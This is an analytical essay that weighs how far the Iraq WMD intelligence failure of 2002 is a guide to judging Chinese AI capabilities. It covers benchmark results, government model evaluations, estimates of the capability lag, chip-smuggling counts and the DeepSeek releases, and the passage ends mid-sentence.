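# How far the Iraq weapons intelligence failure is a guide to judging rival AI capabilities

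## What went wrong over Iraq and what the comparison with AI claims

In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States led an invasion in March 2003, and search teams then found that nearly all of this was wrong. The case has become a standard example of threat inflation, which means presenting a rival's capability or intent as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. The opposite error is complacency, which means treating a rival's capability as smaller or further off than the evidence supports. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people cite Iraq as a warning against trusting alarming claims about what a rival, above all China, can build. How well that warning applies to AI depends on why the agencies got Iraq wrong, a question with a large public record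 and one lasting dispute.

### The Estimate and what the searchers found

The judgement came in a National Intelligence Estimate, a document that sets out the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies and notes any dissents. This Estimate, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), took about three weeks to produce. Three to six months is typical, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Analysts from the agencies met for a single day to settle the text, and nobody sent it to outside experts. An official of the council that produces Estimates later told Senate staff that outsiders would only have supplied "an amen chorus".

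After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons, and the group reported in September 2004. The *Case Study* of Iraq (March 2005) by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had set up, compared the group's findings with the Estimate.

| Weapons | Judgement in October 2002 | Stated confidence | Iraq Survey Group's finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
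| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its program and will probably have a weapon within the decade | Moderate | Iraq made no attempt to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so decayed |
| Biological | Iraq has weapons, and mobile plants to make more | High that it has weapons | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no sign of mobile plants |
| Chemical | Iraq has weapons, probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, and is making more | High that it has weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; no credible sign of new production |

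The agencies got one thing right: Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit. They had only moderate confidence in their nuclear judgement, the gravest of the three.

The Senate committee concluded that most of the major judgements overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. According to the Arms Control Association, the commissioners told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. Both inquiries criticised the way suspicion turned into certainty. Neither blamed analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, lied to inspectors and shut them out in 1998.

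### From suspicion to near certainty

The intelligence failure began with Iraq's old chemical weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's declarations about them did not match what UN inspectors found, and analysts assumed that Iraq still had whatever was unaccounted for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says analysts probably assumed that any weapons Iraq had not provably destroyed still existed and still worked. They had little new information to correct that assumption, and a review published by the CIA found that they relied heavily on information from before late 1998.

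Earlier in 2002 the agencies had estimated the chemical stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons. By October they had raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tons, much of it new, while conceding that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile. Analysts inferred the recent additions from pictures of traffic at ammunition depots, which they read as chemical munitions on the move. After the war the government's own imagery agency concluded that the traffic had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The United States had also more than doubled its picture-taking over suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. The analysts did not know how large the increase was, and they mistook more pictures of activity for more activity.

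The commissioners called this kind of reasoning "layering". Analysts built one judgement on another without carrying forward their doubts about the first. To use invented numbers, if a conclusion takes three steps, each 80 per cent likely given the step before, it is about 51 per cent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but a reader who sees only the last step will think it is 80 per cent likely. Analysts also layered judgements across subjects. One chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little, but moved away from it again because of the reports on biological weapons.

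Analysts also attributed the shortage of fresh evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things. Nuclear analysts at the CIA told the commission that only a very well-placed human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding. This is bad reasoning even if Iraq was good at hiding. A search is certain to find nothing if a country has no weapons, but if weapons are hidden it finds nothing only when the hiding works. An empty search should therefore lower an analyst's estimate, though very little if the concealment is excellent, and can never raise it. In the Estimate, the agencies instead treated the lack of evidence as a reason to raise theirs. They judged that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, and the Senate committee objected that even this admission of ignorance implied a bigger program.

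The judgement about Iraq's biological weapons rested almost wholly on "Curveball", an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency passed on almost 100 reports from him without checking his story, because it thought checking was the analysts' job. Apart from one encounter in May 2000, Americans had no access to him until March 2004.

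In 2001 two foreign services warned that imagery of the site Curveball had described showed a wall across the path his trailers supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of his account. Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to confirm his account. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but his report went into the Estimate anyway. None of the doubts about Curveball reached Secretary of State Colin Powell before he made the American case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, after travel records showed that he was abroad during an accident he claimed to have witnessed.

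The agencies had much better evidence on the nuclear side, which makes the error harder to excuse. In 2001 they obtained samples of high-strength aluminium tubes from a shipment bound for Iraq. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. It said the tubes suited centrifuges poorly and were more likely for an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. The alloy and dimensions matched that rocket exactly, and Iraq had declared it to inspectors in 1996.

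The army analysts who thought the tubes were wrong for rockets did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided what the tubes were for. The government's technical estimates were that making one bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of that size. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run that many. Everyone agreed that the tubes *could* be used in a centrifuge, and many analysts took that as enough to conclude that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

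The document recorded dissents, but they changed little. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not see "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear effort. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading germs. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" therefore covered agencies that agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about the main evidence for it. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public version, showed even less of the doubt. It dropped the words "We judge" from the classified text's opening statement, "We judge that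 Iraq has continued" its weapons programs.

### The earlier mistake in the other direction

Twelve years earlier, the same agencies had underestimated Iraq. In November 1990 they judged that it would probably have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned of a broad effort with several routes to enriched uranium, much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. Their biological estimate was off by more. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of agent, but the figure from Iraq's later declarations was 30,165 litres.

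Analysts remembered this in 2002. The National Intelligence Council later observed that they had feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991", and the agencies cited the post-war revelations in the Estimate. Both inquiries traced the presumption of guilt partly to that shock. It may well have pushed analysts towards the later overestimate, though nobody can say how much it added, since Iraq's lies and obstruction already gave them reason enough for suspicion. If so, their determination to avoid another underestimate helped to produce an overestimate, which makes Iraq an awkward case to cite as a warning only against alarm.

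### A plausible guess or a political product

Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist, studied the failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), which Richard Immerman calls canonical in his introduction to *The Future of Intelligence*, a forum by Immerman, Betts and colleagues (2023). According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review of the book, Jervis considered the agencies' view of Saddam Hussein's motives "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives", but thought they stated it with too much certainty. He doubted that harder questioning would have changed the conclusion much. On this account, better methods would have lowered the agencies' stated confidence but quite possibly led to the same wrong answer.

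The Iraq Survey Group's explanation of Saddam's conduct supports Jervis. Saddam had destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions, but kept obstructing inspectors because he also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. It is hard to guess that a ruler has disarmed when he behaves as if he hasn't, and the commissioners doubted that closer attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the result. Jervis's reading fits the tubes less well, because the commissioners thought the critical facts about them were "known or knowable" at the time.

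Others regard political pressure as decisive. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to Vice President Dick Cheney's repeated visits to CIA headquarters, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed of the Estimate, its many dissents, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon. In 2004 its researchers wrote that the record "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) made a stronger case in its reply to the commission. It noted that the same managers and methods had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001, so bad methods alone could not explain the sharp change in 2002.

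Both inquiries looked for evidence that pressure had changed the agencies' weapons judgements and found none. All the analysts whom the commission questioned denied that it had. But the commission also reported that some managers rewarded the consensus view, and that an Energy Department analyst conceded his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

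Carnegie's argument from timing is good, though new intelligence, rather than political pressure, explains part of the leap. Curveball's reports began in January 2000, and the agencies raised their biological estimate that year, before Bush took office. The tubes came to light in March 2001. But the agencies' stated confidence rose more than the evidence justified. In December 2000, with Curveball already their main source, they wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2002 they had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, based on more reports from Curveball and three weak confirmations. This excess confidence is consistent with political pressure, the overconfidence Jervis describes, or both.

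How politicians used the intelligence is a separate and clearer matter. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, Senator Jay Rockefeller said on the release of the committee's final reports that the administration "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or contradicted. Officials can exaggerate a threat this way even when their analysts are sincere.

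### The argument carried over to AI

The disputed AI claims concern frontier models, which are those among the most capable at a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. The closest equivalent in the Iraq case was the batch of seized tubes.

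Written out as premises, the comparison runs like this:

1. The rival's capability is largely hidden. (The subject of "How much of a rival's AI can be observed".)
2. Analysts fill the gap with assumptions. (The subject of "DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the error of underestimation", where the question is which way the assumptions lean.)
3. Those who want a strong response favour alarming readings. (The subject of "Weighing threat inflation against complacency", along with the missile gap, an earlier American scare about Soviet missiles.)
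4. Acting on a false alarm is very costly. (Also a subject of "Weighing threat inflation against complacency", where the cost of missing a real threat stands against it.)

The conclusion is that alarming claims about a rival's AI need strong public evidence. "What the comparison supports and where it fails" discusses the whole argument. Premise 2 does not by itself favour alarm. In 1990, analysts filled the gap by assuming that a program nobody had detected was not far along.

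These premises are reconstructed from the causes that the inquiries found. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a different lesson in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post in which he says he is not an expert on the war. From 1997 one faction of the Republican foreign policy establishment had argued for regime change in Iraq. Bush campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy, and before the attacks of 11 September 2001 that faction was one of several in his administration, none of them dominant. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they fitted the faction's general view that rogue states endanger America, and so the regime change it already favoured became policy. Shlegeris stresses that elites drove the choice and that there was little public demand for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one.

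His main point is that a shock can empower a faction that already had an agenda, even if that agenda is only loosely related to the shock. In his AI example, a disaster caused by AI misuse might empower people who worry mainly about AI systems taking control, and they might then choose bad policies or carry them out badly. The false belief about weapons is secondary in the post. He attributes it to confirmation bias, political pressure and deference to secret evidence, and perhaps to overcorrection for the earlier underestimate.

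That differs from the argument about rival capability, because his example works even if nobody misjudged a rival. But it is relevant to premise 3. A commenter on the post applied the idea to the shock over DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose 2025 models surprised many Americans. The commenter thought the shock had probably strengthened the laissez-faire side in Washington, although many people argued that it made export controls more important. If the commenter is right, news of a stronger rival does not always help those who want a strong response.

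## How much of a rival's AI can be observed

The first two premises of the comparison are that a rival's capability is largely hidden and that analysts fill the gap with assumptions. Both were true of Iraq, where analysts had no weapon to examine. Outsiders can see much more of Chinese AI. They can read developers' papers, download and run many of the models, score them on benchmarks and trace some of the chips. But all of these sources can mislead, and they don't cover some of what a government most wants to know.

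### Papers and downloadable weights

Some Chinese developers disclose enough for outsiders to estimate the scale of their training fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and rates that figure "Confident". The database has no figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025.

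The weakness of papers is that developers choose which results to report. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of them tested vision or multi-step work with software tools, and none tested hacking or the handling of long documents. Such a selection can make a model look better than it is, even if every score is accurate.

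Developers have less control over what people find in downloaded weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model on tasks that the developer never saw, and the tasks it completes show the minimum that the rival can do. Iraq's aluminium tubes gave analysts no such minimum, because they had two possible uses.

Failure on a test proves less than success, because the testers may have run the model badly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, met this problem with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Testers who rent an open model from a hosting company may also get a subtly degraded version. CAISI avoids this by downloading the weights and running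 them on its own cloud servers.

A high benchmark score can also be misleading, because questions that circulate online can end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. A held-out test hides its questions or answers from developers so that they cannot train a model on them.

### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. Its published scores put V4 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. A week later, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are two estimates of V4's capability lag, the time between one country's or group's models reaching a level of performance and another's matching it. The Cipher Brief (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 release acknowledged a gap of three to six months,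 which is longer than the benchmarks DeepSeek chose would suggest.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out: PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating programs between programming languages, and a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (inferred from a sample of tasks) |
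| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
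| All | CAISI's combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 scored within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks, and was ahead on four of them. It scored 14 to 17 points lower on the other three, the two held-out tests and a set of hacking challenges. DeepSeek's report had included none of these three.

To get a single score, CAISI borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

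p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The statisticians then look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole record of successes and failures.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies them by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, leads V4 by 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, which multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, about 12.5. On tasks where V4 succeeds half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and those of GPT-5.5 are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93 per cent. Where V4 succeeds one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58 per cent of the time.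 CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points on each score, so the true factor could plausibly be between about 10 and 16.

That is a big gap, but it is an average of very uneven results. The two models tied on one of the mathematics contests. CAISI also gave each domain equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, and the hacking challenges each counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. If CAISI had weighted the nine benchmarks equally, V4 would probably have looked less far behind.

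There are two broader objections to the result. First, outsiders cannot check PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks secret and had not yet published a full description. CAISI cannot fully remove this objection, because the secrecy also stops developers from training on the test. Second, CAISI is part of the government department that administers the controls on chip exports to China, so the department has an interest in the result. That interest could bias the result towards complacency rather than alarm, because a report that China's best model is eight months behind suggests that the controls are working.

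CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that CAISI had set the model up correctly for answering questions, but weaker evidence that it had done so for PortBench and the hacking challenges, where a model has to work through many steps with tools. Anyone who doubts the scores on the public benchmarks can download V4 and rerun the tests.

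None of this protects against selective publication, because officials who decide which results come out can distort the public picture without altering any scores. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, came out a week after the model was announced. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments. Khanna opposes the administration and was relying on those reports.

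The best support for CAISI's finding comes from outside government, in *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong. It found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It suggests that developers of open models may fail to filter benchmark questions out of their training data, or may tune their models to the tests. It also suggests that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use hosting companies to keep private questions away from Chinese developers, and bad hosting lowers scores. In addition, OpenAI had access to one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised the scores of closed models.

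### A more private index

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, released version 5 of its widely used Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60 per cent of the weight. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points in the previous version to 12. The open-weight model in that comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. The gap between the best model and the best one that people could already download was 26 points.

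Secrecy may well have caused some of the change by exposing a weakness that public tests had hidden, but the company also changed the tasks. It added two benchmarks, revised three and dropped three. The revised physics test leaves out 30 of 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt, and dropping easy questions widens a gap even if nobody has cheated. Suppose one model solves 60 of the 70 questions and another solves 50, and both solve all 30 easy ones. The gap is 14 percentage points. On the remaining 40 questions they solve 30 and 20, so the gap becomes 25 points.

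Some details of the new index also don't fit a simple explanation based on memorised answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of the index's coding benchmarks. The score of the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, falls from 58 to 35 when testers run it at its lowest effort setting, a drop almost twice the size of the 12-point gap.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Policymakers usually want to know the gap in months, and there are several published estimates besides those already mentioned. Epoch AI has measured the gap for Chinese models and, in a later analysis, for open-weight models, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by a method similar to CAISI's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, both rely on indexes from Artificial Analysis.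 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open software and would like the gap to be small.

| Source | Models | Yardstick | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two held out | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months |
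| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, without ARC-AGI-2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks; public benchmarks | 8 to 10 months; 4 to 6 months |
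| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

The choice of tests affects the estimated lag most. DeepSeek V4 Pro appears in the table twice, with lags of 2.2 and 8 months. Even CAISI's own figures are hard to compare with one another. GLM-5.2 looks two months closer to the frontier than V4 did, but CAISI's results for it did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 did worst.

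The estimates also cover different models and periods. The "Chinese" and "open-weight" groups only partly overlap, since Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its strongest models private and Amazon's open-weight Ergo is American. This has made little difference lately, as counting only Chinese open models gives nearly the same LessWrong results from mid-2024 onwards. The period probably matters more, because Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average going back to 2023, while its four-month figure covers only 2026.

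The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined. Raschka counted the days since a closed model first matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. This gave a lag of 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although the model had not changed. All the figures in the table measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' present level. A government planning ahead would rather know how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level, which requires a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward-looking lag at about five months on Epoch AI's index but, projecting the trend forward, expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement in April.

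All of these estimates rely on release dates, but models exist before they are released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, these estimates understate the American lead.

Analysts disagree about whether the gap is growing. The LessWrong analysis finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has widened since. yaroslavvb finds that it was widest, at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and has shrunk since. An official could cite a respectable estimate to argue for either alarm or calm. But the disagreement is over a lag of somewhere between two and ten months, and everyone in the table finds that the followers are behind, whereas in 2002 the agencies were wrong about whether the weapons existed at all.

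### Counting chips

Compute limits how large a model a developer can train and how many copies it can run, so analysts try to count China's chips. Counting them is much closer to traditional intelligence work, because the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggled chips don't appear in published sales figures.

Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign makers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Estimates of smuggled chips are far less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate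 of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes that as about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies roughly 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the range for smuggling gives a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million, with smuggled chips making up from a fifth to more than half. The actual uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the 1.2 million as exact.

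Investigators have found several ways to look for the missing chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce such a mismatch, though customs records can disagree for other reasons. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined trade data with Chinese government records and company ownership records, and traced restricted chips to buyers that included universities. The models may also contain clues. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

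Another approach is to estimate the number of chips from how much AI people in China use. ChinaTalk did this and got a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. But owners never keep all their chips busy. If China uses only 20 per cent of its total capacity at any time, the same demand implies 2.8 million. The 20 per cent is an assumption, based partly on conversations, and it makes the answer five times larger. Premise 2 applies here too, but this assumption is published, so readers can redo the calculation with another number, which readers of the public version of the 2002 Estimate could not do.

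Estimates of computing power also depend on the unit used. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed for sale in China under the export rules, as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. The count is low because the unit mainly reflects strength in training, but the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. The think tank IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on which measure of performance is used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

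People with good access to the industry still disagree about the scale of smuggling. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Remotely accessed chips are rented in other countries, so even a perfect count of the chips inside China would miss some of the compute available to Chinese developers.

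Even an exact count of a rival's chips would be a poor guide to capability, and anyone who relied on chips alone would have underrated DeepSeek's R1. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, but R1 scored well above GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index. R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4, and developers had learned in the meantime to train better models with less compute.

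### What stays hidden

A rival's released models show only the minimum it can do. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap with the United States "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". It could be larger because American companies also hold models back. Developers have commercial reasons to release their best work fairly soon, which limits how far ahead a secret model is likely to be. A state program would not have those reasons.

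Benchmarks are also weak evidence of military use. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. Aaron Estes, a former US defence official, argued in the same article that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to those who deploy them faster and connect them to command systems and operational data. If he is right, a country with slightly worse models could have the more effective military AI. Downloading a Chinese model does not give outsiders access to the systems that the Chinese armed forces have built around it.

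Intentions are even harder to observe. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. No test of a model can confirm or refute that judgement, or show what China's leaders would do with the lead. Analysts depend instead on public statements, past behaviour and whatever secret sources they have, which are much the same kinds of evidence they used to judge Saddam Hussein's intentions.

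## DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the error of underestimation

Analysts who lack evidence about a rival have to assume something, and in 2002 they assumed the worst about Iraq. In 2023 and 2024, several prominent American experts on Chinese AI made the opposite assumption.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding advised the Senate Intelligence Committee to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities" (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, 2023). He quoted an article on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that he had written with two colleagues: "China trails years, not months, behind its international competitors." His reasons included a shortage of advanced chips, too little good training text in Chinese, political limits on speech and a Chinese habit of waiting for foreign developers to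 pioneer new approaches.

A month later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that China was "a couple years behind", according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). He thought American chip controls were holding it back but predicted that China would eventually win. After a visit to China, he told TIME that the gap was "two to three years".

Schmidt changed his mind before DeepSeek became famous. In November 2024 he said at Harvard that the United States was falling behind. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reports that he thought Chinese companies had gathered enough chips "to pull it off".

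Epoch AI's later measurements put the Chinese lag since 2023 at 4 to 14 months. If that is right, "years" was too long even when Ding and Schmidt said it. But Ding's main argument is that Chinese businesses are slow to adopt new technology, which no model release can refute.

### V3, R1 and the fall in share prices

DeepSeek began as part of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which spun it off in 2023. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 designed for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The company reported performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours,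 which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek started from V3 and added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In a trial version, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on a high-school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the finished model with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, using OpenAI's published scores because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from China.

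| Benchmark | Skill | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Investors had largely ignored V3, but they panicked over R1. In late January Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent in a day. TechSpot put the loss at a record $600 billion and attributed it to fears that developers would no longer need so many expensive chips.

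### Quality, cost, chips and the company

Anyone who thought in late 2024 that China was two years behind had underestimated the quality of its models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched it in mathematics, though not in recalling facts. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) call this "objectively impressive" but explain that catching up was easy at the time because training models to reason was new and small amounts of compute still produced large gains. They expected the gap to widen again as developers spent more. A month before R1, Google had released a cheaper reasoning model that Patel and colleagues considered about as good, but it got little attention.

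People first underestimated DeepSeek's cost efficiency and then overestimated it. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training of one model. DeepSeek stated next to the figure that it left out earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Patel and colleagues put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The caveat got lost as the number spread, much as "We judge" disappeared from the public version of the 2002 Estimate, and the popular story became that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

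As the cost of one training run, the figure is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed roughly

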